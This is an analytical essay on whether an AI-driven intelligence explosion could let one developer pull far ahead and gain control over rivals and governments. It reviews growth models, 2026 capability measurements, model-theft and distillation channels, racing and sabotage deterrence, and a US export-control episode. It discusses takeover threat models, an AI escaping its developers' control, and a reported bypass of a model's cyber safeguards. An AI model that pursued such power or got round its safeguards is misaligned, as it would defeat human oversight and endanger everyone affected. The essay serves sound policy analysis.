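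He first argues that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so those who predict it need strong evidence, and he thought they had little. They now have more. AI does a measurable share of AI research, and several published estimates of the feedback are close to the threshold. But all this evidence concerns the beginning of the process, so it gives good reason to take a sharp acceleration seriously but much weaker reason to expect a thousandfold rise in intelligence.

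Thorstad also objects that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. He adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

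This is the exponent b in the model. Defenders of an explosion accept that it is above zero, but whether an explosion can happen depends on how large it is. Moore's law is a surprising example to choose, because it shows a return on research effort of about 5, far above the threshold. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort had to double only about four times to keep pace. Research can therefore speed itself up even as ideas become much harder to find, if those ideas improve whatever does the research.

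However, doubling the number of transistors in a computer does not make it twice as good at research. Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

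Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have also followed that pattern, rising by a roughly constant amount each time computing doubles. But Walsh's point about chess ratings can also support the opposite conclusion, because a linear rise in a score can mean exponential growth in something that matters more. Thorstad's conclusion depends on how much each point adds to research productivity. It holds at 9 per cent a point but fails at 15 per cent or more, even though the scores rise in a straight line.

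He also expects bottlenecks. Even if AI made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous, the remaining tenth would limit the speed-up to tenfold. The 2026 measurements give this objection good support, because they show that AI is much better at some research tasks than at others. But a tenfold speed-up would still be enough for the argument about power, which requires only a large speed-up.

Finally, Thorstad points to physical limits. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, circuits overheat, and transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Companies have since kept total computing growing by buying more chips. They may struggle to continue, partly for political reasons. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An explosion driven by software alone would need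 no new data centres, so these limits matter mainly because they restrict the number of experiments that can be run.

Another of Thorstad's objections to Chalmers applies to every estimate in the table. Chalmers supported his claim that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that one observation from the early days of a field, when discoveries were easy, cannot show that the pattern will last. Today's estimates use far more data, but those data still come from research that people led. Forethought concedes that the return must fall to zero at some limit, and argues only that there is no reason to expect that limit to be just above human level.

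### What the measurements of 2026 found

Outsiders can test very little of this themselves. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a publicly available AI system to train a language model from scratch. The system did so without further instructions, then found ways to improve the result. The model was poor, as one would expect with the computing power available to an ordinary user. The exercise showed that AI can carry out the steps, but not that it could build a system better than itself.

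The companies have better data, but they also have an interest in how people interpret it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks how much researchers use AI agents, how they spend their time, and outputs such as experiments and a capability index. The company estimates that when agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 per cent of them without help.

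Results varied widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

The 46 per cent figure is hard to interpret because researchers chose which tasks to hand over. The agents' success rate across all work of that length could be lower if researchers kept back tasks they expected the agents to fail, or higher if they kept the easy ones for themselves. The figure also doesn't measure speed.

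Tests on set problems don't depend on which tasks researchers hand over to AI, but AI's results on them are also uneven. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their models show that AI generally beats people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fails at complex debugging. Set problems also differ from the real work of training a large model, so success on them may not carry over to that work.

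*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic has also compared the decisions AI and human researchers made during AI research. Claude models from 2025 made better decisions than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than finding a new method, but it is a large part of what senior researchers do.

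### Why automating tasks is not the same as speeding up progress

A large rise in AI's success rate on research tasks may speed up research only slightly, as a rough calculation shows. If tasks of two to four hours take up half of a laboratory's research time, and AI completes 46 per cent of them without using any human time, people save 23 per cent of their time and research goes about 1.3 times as fast. At half that success rate, it would go about 1.13 times as fast. Doubling the success rate makes research only 15 per cent faster. This calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the work and repairing failures.

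As Cotra and Piper pointed out, most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few per cent of the work, so a modest effect today is weak evidence that the effect will stay modest. If AI did everything except choose which experiments were worth running, the laboratory could work only as fast as people made those choices.

Extra research effort may also only keep progress steady, because ideas become harder to find. With a = b = 1, for example, software that is four times better needs four times the research effort to keep growing at the same rate. AI could supply all of that effort without speeding up progress.

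Measures of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Engineers there estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold, and technical workers in a METR survey estimated theirs at between 1.4 and 2 times. These figures come from different groups, so they do not trace one effect through successive stages, but they fit the expectation that much of the extra code goes into work that does little to advance the next model, such as small conveniences or experiments that nobody would previously have bothered to run.

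Even a real acceleration may be brief. AI helps most where a computer can check the answer quickly, for instance in making a program run faster. But if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code can only double its speed. Likewise, if an AI system depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing and AI can improve only one, cutting that one's computing to zero would only halve the total. Progress then jumps and stalls, which the paper calls a growth spurt.

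The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at improving AI software, which is all the feedback loop requires, without becoming much better at medicine, negotiation or military planning. Someone trying to turn a lead in AI into power would need those other abilities, unless skill at hacking or research proved to be enough. Narrow progress might still spread to other fields, for example if it led to a way to make models learn new subjects from very little data.

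### What experts have predicted

Many specialists found an intelligence explosion plausible before any of these measurements existed. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about a feedback loop where AI does most research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 53 per cent thought this at least 50 per cent likely.

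The result is striking, but it gives no dates, because the scenario begins only after AI has taken over most research. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on all technology.

A smaller METR study from August 2025 covered a nearer outcome that is easier to check, a tripling by 2029 in the growth rate of "effective compute". This measure combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that experts gave the tripling a median chance of 20 per cent, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without help.

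Clark's forecast is compatible with the others, because an AI system might be able to build its successor but no faster than people could, or a company might choose not to let it. His forecast is also later, and he works at a company that expects to build such a system. The forecast of a tripling comes closer to the claim on which the argument about power depends, because it is about speed.

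## Whether a leading developer could stay ahead

Faster AI research would favour one developer over the rest only if its capability lead widened and its rivals could not catch up. In November 2026, the best released models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within about three months of one another. But the companies also have stronger models that outsiders cannot test, and a gap of a few months would matter much more if progress became several times faster.

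### The gap between released models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results in coding, science, office work and other fields into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table adds scores from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* as of 23 November and from *Meta*, its page on Meta's models.

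| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | 15 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | 21 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4 Max | 43 | 22 |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which was about ten weeks older. At that rate, Anthropic was roughly six weeks ahead of OpenAI and ten weeks ahead of Google. Meta was far behind despite buying AI chips on an enormous scale, so computing power alone does not keep a company near the front.

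In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. By September, OpenAI had drawn level, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). If self-improvement had already been widening Anthropic's lead, that lead should not have disappeared in three months.

Which company leads also depends on the test. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but puts Claude three points ahead in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra above Claude Fable 5.2 on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real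 work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models on Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Many of the best are Chinese. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions are not published, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train their models towards public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

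*How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a shorter lag. It measures the time between each record-setting open model and the earliest closed model with the same Artificial Analysis score. By this measure, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z AI, was 3.4 months behind. The two analyses also differ on the trend. In the first, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In the second, it was smallest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much later model.

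Later scores fit the longer estimate better. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models six points behind the leader, and in July Artificial Analysis (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 four points behind. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 19 points behind. At OpenAI's recent pace of five points in ten weeks, gaining 19 points would take about nine months.

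The rise from four points to 19 doesn't prove that the gap grew, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests during the year. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 64.9 in June and 60 in July. But GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on the November version, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was still well behind a model more than two months old.

### Models that stay inside the companies

None of these rankings include unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of these models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other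 proofs.

A public ranking can therefore conceal a lead. Suppose one company releases each model six months after finishing it, and another releases each model after one month. If their public models are equally good, the first company is five months ahead. A ranking can also exaggerate a lead if the company at the top releases its models sooner than its rivals do. Mills describes powerful internal models at both companies but does not compare them, so her report is not evidence that either company is ahead of the other.

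The companies may soon keep more of their best AI to themselves. Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might instead get narrower products for science or business. A company that did this could keep using its best AI for research, while competitors lost the chance to study it.

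The same fears could also shrink a lead. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that may slow its releases, and Anthropic says it delayed training a recent model to improve security. Some insiders want to stop training new models altogether. If the leader alone did so, its rivals would catch up.

### How rivals catch up

Much of what one developer learns eventually reaches the others. Burtsev (2026) notes in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that research organisations watch their competitors, exchange scientific information, reuse software, recruit from the same pool of people and sometimes use the same models. A published method is available to everyone at once. A researcher who changes jobs can also bring unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed, so the new employer need not repeat them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe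 that talented people still move between leading laboratories and between countries.

A rival can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, a method called distillation. It can collect these answers through the service that ordinary customers use, so it needs no inside access.

Companies now try to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards covering requests related to distillation, as well as potentially harmful requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A flagged message could go to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis saw this happen in about 8 per cent of its test tasks, mostly on scientific questions, but that rate is little evidence of how much copying the safeguards stop. Rivals also cannot distil a model that the leader keeps private, because they cannot query it.

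Theft does not have that limit, because it works whether or not a developer has released its model. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files, and whoever steals the files has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and think it very unlikely that quick fixes could bring them to level four or five within a few months. They wrote this in July 2025, and AI may since have helped both attackers and defenders.

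Anyone who steals a model still needs chips to run it and people who can improve it. A state that stole one model but couldn't improve it would catch up briefly and then fall behind again.

Some of these channels might close if competition intensified. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the movement of staff and the number of open-weight frontier models as evidence that countries are not yet in a real race, since a race would make both unlikely. If they are right, the gaps in 2026 are small partly because of openness that a race would end.

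### How a leader pulls away

The leader can use its better AI to speed up its own research, but this advantage looks small at present. Anthropic's survey of its engineers implied that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index added about 9 per cent to research productivity. A two-point lead, like the one GPT-6 Astra had over Claude Fable 5.1, would then add about 19 per cent. If progress sped up by the same amount, the leader would gain a little over two months on its rival each year, and leaks and published methods could easily cancel that gain.

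The cost of running the AI matters too. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, an average task costs about $26.50 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $4 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These are customer prices, but if the companies' own costs differ in the same proportion, OpenAI could attempt more than six tasks for what Anthropic spends on one. For research that involves many attempts and has easily checked answers, GPT-6.2 Astra might be more useful despite ranking second.

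More computing power lets a developer run more copies of its AI and more experiments. The amount of computing power can also determine who can use a new capability. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows by about a quarter each year. A developer that has twice the computing power it needs when it reaches AGI runs short before superintelligence, while one that has eight times what it needs does not. Two laboratories with equally good software could therefore reach superintelligence years apart. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown much faster than in this example, so a real shortage might be less severe.

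Secrecy protects a lead from copying, but it can also slow the leader down. If a laboratory lets fewer people see each result, its own researchers may repeat work or miss useful connections. If rivals respond by keeping their methods secret too, the leader can no longer learn from them.

### Whether rivals would be only slightly behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that winning a race to AGI would be less likely to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage than supporters of a race believe. They picture AI advancing through numbered capability levels. Supporters seem to assume that at some level, AI lets its owner dominate everyone with weaker AI, even a rival one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the owner might need a much larger lead, such as level 30 against level 15.

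They doubt that anyone would get so far ahead. Adding computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. Rivals could also distil or steal the leader's models, and states might sabotage its work. They acknowledge that these arguments aren't conclusive, since better algorithms might let the leader keep accelerating and better security might prevent theft.

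If AI capability advances in levels, as they describe, however, a constant time lead can still mean a growing capability lead. A rival three months behind is one level behind when each level takes three months, but 15 levels behind if research speeds up until each level takes six days. Theft would help less at that speed, because a thief who needed 30 days to steal a model and get it running would be five levels behind by then.

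This example requires progress to speed up fifteenfold. Forethought's guess about full automation implies progress only three to six times as fast, so a rival three months behind would trail by three to six levels. That gap is much larger than today's but well short of 15 levels, and nobody knows how many levels domination would require.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that an intelligence explosion could open a large gap between the leading developer and its rivals. They answer that such rapid development would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no human group would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race. But it does not show that rivals would stay close, because one laboratory's AI could still get far ahead and escape its control.

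They also model the choice between racing and restraint as a game between two countries. After accounting for the dangers of a race and doubts about the prize, they give each country a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is better whatever the rival does.

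That is correct in the strict sense, but on these numbers racing is better than restraint if the rival races and no worse if it doesn't. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival would race with 60 per cent probability when you race, racing would give you 1.8 on average, and restraint would do better only if it reduced that probability to below 40 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact payoffs, so the calculation shows only how much their conclusion depends on influencing the rival.

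### Closed laboratories and networks that share

Burtsev's paper, from September 2026, offers a way to work out whether a small lead would grow or fade. It measures AI research capability by how cheaply a system can do a fixed set of tasks, on a logarithmic scale. Three quantities determine what happens after a small improvement:

- a, the amount by which the improvement could raise the productivity of later research;
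- χ, the fraction of that gain that survives the testing, training and other work needed to build the next system;
- σ, the rate at which further improvements become harder.

They give a reproduction number,

R = χa/σ,

which resembles the number of people that each infected person infects in an epidemic. If R is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. If R is below 1, the effect fades.

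The same reasoning applies to a small head start over an otherwise identical rival, as long as neither copies the other. An improvement helps with further research only after a full development cycle, so the head start can grow at most R-fold per cycle on the logarithmic scale, however many researchers the leader has. Suppose the leader's AI is 1.1 times as cost-effective as the rival's, R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months. After two years, the leader's AI would be at most about 1.6 times as cost-effective. R also falls as good ideas run out, unless a new approach opens up more.

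Burtsev then connects several developers, so that an improvement at one can help the others. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own and gain another 0.15 from each of the other two. Improvements would fade at any one laboratory in isolation, but the connected group has a reproduction number of 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass between laboratories.

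The paper compares three such networks. The times in the table run from 2026 until the first developer reaches each threshold, and research effort is relative to a common baseline.

| Network | Research effort | Length of feedback delay | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open network | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
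| Competing global blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

In the closed case, the leading laboratory starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1 and the others start below it. The laboratories share little, and their capabilities gradually diverge. In the open case, every developer is below 1 on its own, but strong sharing raises the network above 1. The network reaches superintelligence about four years before the closed laboratories, despite less research effort and a longer delay. The competing blocs reach AGI first because they put in more effort, but weaker sharing and slower feedback then slow them down.

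Burtsev calls all the strategic parameters illustrative and chose them to show different mechanisms, not to describe real companies or countries, so these dates are not forecasts. The strength of sharing is especially important. If each of the three laboratories in the earlier example gained only 0.05 from each of the others, their combined number would be 0.9, and openness would not make their improvements grow.

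In the model, an intelligence explosion can happen across a whole industry even if no developer could produce one alone. A developer might also lose by keeping its work secret. Suppose one of the three laboratories that gain 0.15 from each other stops sharing but goes on learning from the other two. Those two now have a combined number of only 0.95, and the secretive laboratory has 0.8 by itself, so improvements fade at all three. A laboratory whose own number was already above 1 could stop sharing and its improvements would still grow, which makes it the kind of developer most likely to pull away from everyone else.

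## Whether more capable AI gives control over rivals and governments

The last step in the argument for a single winner is that a developer far ahead in AI could use it to gain control over governments, even though they have armies, police and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. No one has yet had AI capable enough to attempt this.

### Defeating a country that can retaliate

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would have to do two things to give one state a decisive military advantage. It would have to improve that state's forces extremely quickly, before other states could interfere or build their own superintelligence. It would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating, because the threat of retaliation can deter even a stronger state. The United States, for example, might eventually win an all-out war with China, but it will not risk losing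 a major city to do so.

Stopping nuclear retaliation is very difficult. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear warheads, and an attacker's AI has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of stopping all 200. Even at 99.9 per cent per warhead, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one gets through. In practice the outcomes would not be independent. An AI that took over the command network might stop every warhead at once, or might stop none because of a single mistake about the network. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real arsenal, so its leaders would have to trust the AI's prediction that the plan would work.

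This condition applies to conquest, but a leader might want something less. It could perhaps hold back a rival's AI research with repeated cyber-attacks until the leader's own economy and armed forces were far larger. Each attack would be too small to justify a nuclear response, and a government seems very unlikely to start a nuclear war over damaged computer chips. The rival would keep its warheads and its independence at home, but it would lose influence over almost everything else.

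### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous for the country that started it. Their argument assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and that states understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. They adopt both assumptions because supporters of a race need them, but do not claim that the first is true.

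If China believed that an American project was about to leave it unable to defend itself, it would have reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. China might not attack if it did not understand the danger, but then it would not be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but that would be difficult at that scale. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. If China could steal the AI, the American lead would disappear, and if it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack.

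A state that avoided war might still lose control of its AI. To beat every army and every other AI system, the AI would have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its enemies. So if the United States raced to build such an AI to protect democracy from China, it could lose its own democracy.

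Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other country holds back, restraint yields 10p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better whenever a country thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance, or about 11 per cent, of holding back. This is a stronger case for restraint than the game in *Against racing to AGI*, where a country that raced alone did as well as it would have under mutual restraint.

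The result depends on how much a country gains by winning alone. If that were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other country did. The three dangers are reasons to think it is worth much less, but one of them, the concentration of power at home, might look like a benefit to a president who expected to command the superintelligence. For that president, winning alone could be worth more than mutual restraint, even if it was a disaster for everyone else. A model that treats each state as a single rational actor leaves out this difference between a leader's interests and the country's.

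Restraint also requires a way to check what the other side is doing. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. They are optimistic about verification, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other countries could see and could tell apart from civilian ones. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public, and an intelligence explosion driven by better software would not need new buildings. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that much smaller training runs would make control harder.

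### Deterrence by sabotage

A different proposal relies on the threat of attack to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a state sought a "strategic monopoly", meaning sole possession of AI powerful enough to dominate other states, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. In their view, this threat would deter any state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

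The sabotage could escalate in stages, from covert interference with a model's training, through open cyber-attacks, to missile strikes on data centres. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi describes measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose to limit this escalation. States would build data centres far from cities, distinguish acceptable projects from threatening ones, and use AI to help with inspections.

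If deterrence held, the leader would never become capable enough for anyone to find out whether capability brought control. Sabotage that delayed the leader by three months would erase a three-month lead, but a rival two years behind would need to cause eight such delays. If each attack carried a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, eight attacks would carry a 57 per cent chance.

One objection is that rivals might not notice an attempt to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticises the proposal's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. Unlike a missile launch, which is a distinct event, such an attempt might begin when a company assigns more of its existing computers to AI research. Spies could learn more than satellites can show, and the leading companies have thousands of employees who might be sources. But the spies would still have to judge how capable an unreleased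 model was and how fast it was improving, which even its developers find hard.

Rivals might also see the attempt and do nothing. Zvi points out that deterrence requires every side to believe that the others take superintelligence seriously and will act, and that their action will either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is much harder to define than a bomb, so a government would have even more excuses to wait. Sabotage may also achieve little, since a company can keep backup copies of a model and resume training.

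AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence, which rests on the threat of retaliation. A country with well-hidden missiles can wait until someone attacks it and still strike back. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before it is sure, because by the time it is sure it may be too late. This makes both false alarms and hesitation more dangerous.

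In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford finds it unclear whether the proposal is a prediction of how states will behave or a recommendation for how they should. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) maintain that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage, and that the right measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into stable deterrence. The prediction that states will attempt sabotage is more convincing than the plan to make deterrence stable. Frightened governments may well attempt sabotage even if it is unreliable, so a leader cannot count on finishing undisturbed. But if data centres are easy to sabotage, the leader can sabotage them too, probably with better AI, and might disable its rivals' projects before they could threaten its own.

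### If the defenders' AI improves too

Most stories in which one AI or its owners take over the world give the winner extraordinary new technology and leave everyone else much as they are. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this is the main mistake in the AI 2027 scenario (*My response to AI 2027*, 2025). He points out that in the scenario medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a biological attack kills almost everyone in 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by then, the second strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

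Buterin estimates that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would barely spread. He also expects software security to favour defenders eventually, because developers could use AI to find flaws in their programs before releasing them. People could also protect themselves against manipulation by having their own AI check what they read. These defences need not be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI or a government that already had a lot to lose.

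All this depends on defenders having good AI and using it. Buterin says that the attacker must not control those responsible for physical security, and that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. His argument therefore shows that a moderate lead may bring much less control than people assume, but it doesn't refute the fourth step for a leader with an enormous lead.

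Delays in installing defences increase an attacker's effective lead. If an attacker's AI is three months ahead and defenders take six months to install anything new, the attacker faces defences designed by AI nine months older than its own. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, adds that all the best AI systems in the scenario belong to one coalition, so people would be relying on the attackers to invent their defences, and the coalition could supply poor ones. Buterin's argument therefore requires the second-best AI to be independent as well as capable.

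### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, a four-year lead that was far longer than the gap between the leading AI companies in 2026. Yet during that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The Americans responded by flying in food and coal.

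Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known for his pacifism, proposed preventive strikes. But the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty a year later, and the Soviet army could have responded by advancing into Western Europe. American leaders also had little wish to start another world war, and they could not have occupied a country as large as the Soviet Union.

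Rivals' progress was hard to judge then too. American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. Spies had passed Manhattan Project secrets to Moscow, which helped Soviet scientists catch up.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could make a monopoly more useful. An atomic bomb could not help the United States design a better bomb and so extend its lead, but AI might help its owner develop better AI. AI might also do the work of the soldiers and officials that an occupation needs, whereas a bomb can destroy a city but cannot police it. And AI might disable an army without killing civilians, which would remove one reason for restraint. On the other hand, a country that led in AI today would face several countries with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1947.

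The monopoly is good evidence that having the most powerful weapon does not automatically bring control. It is weaker evidence about whether a more determined government could have gained control, and it is only one case.

### Invention and diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares three industrial revolutions and finds that being first to invent a technology mattered less to the rise of great powers than spreading it through the economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in new industries such as synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook the other powers because it used machine tools across much more of its manufacturing. In the 1980s, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, while American businesses used computers more widely. Ding attributes much of the difference to how many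 ordinary engineers a country trained, rather than to its best inventors.

He and Allan Dafoe have applied similar reasoning to military power. They found that electricity's effects on warfare were broad and slow, and favoured countries with a strong industrial base. Katzke and Futerman use this work to argue that if AI's benefits arrive gradually, a country can stay competitive without being at the frontier, and no leader would get far enough ahead to dominate the others.

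Like these technologies, AI has uses almost everywhere, and the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would similarly slow its adoption. But Ding explains differences in economic growth over decades, not whether one state could disable another's forces in a month. His explanation also depends on a shortage of trained people. AI that could do an engineer's work might remove that shortage, and a country with enough chips could then adopt AI much faster than any earlier technology.

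The history Ding describes also bears on the fourth step. The United States became the largest economy in the world without gaining control of Germany or Britain, so even a country that leads in both invention and diffusion may have to bargain with the others. To control them, it would need an advantage much larger, or much more sudden, than in any of Ding's cases.

### June 2026

An AI company has to deal with its own government before it can dominate any other. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models, which it had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within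 hours.

Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government did not publish its legal basis, but he thought it had probably used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. Export control law applies most clearly to model weights, which customers never receive when they use a model over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

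The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber-weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model Anthropic tested, including a Chinese one, could produce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report.

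Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for the government's tests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. General access to Fable returned the next day, while Mythos remained limited to approved organisations.

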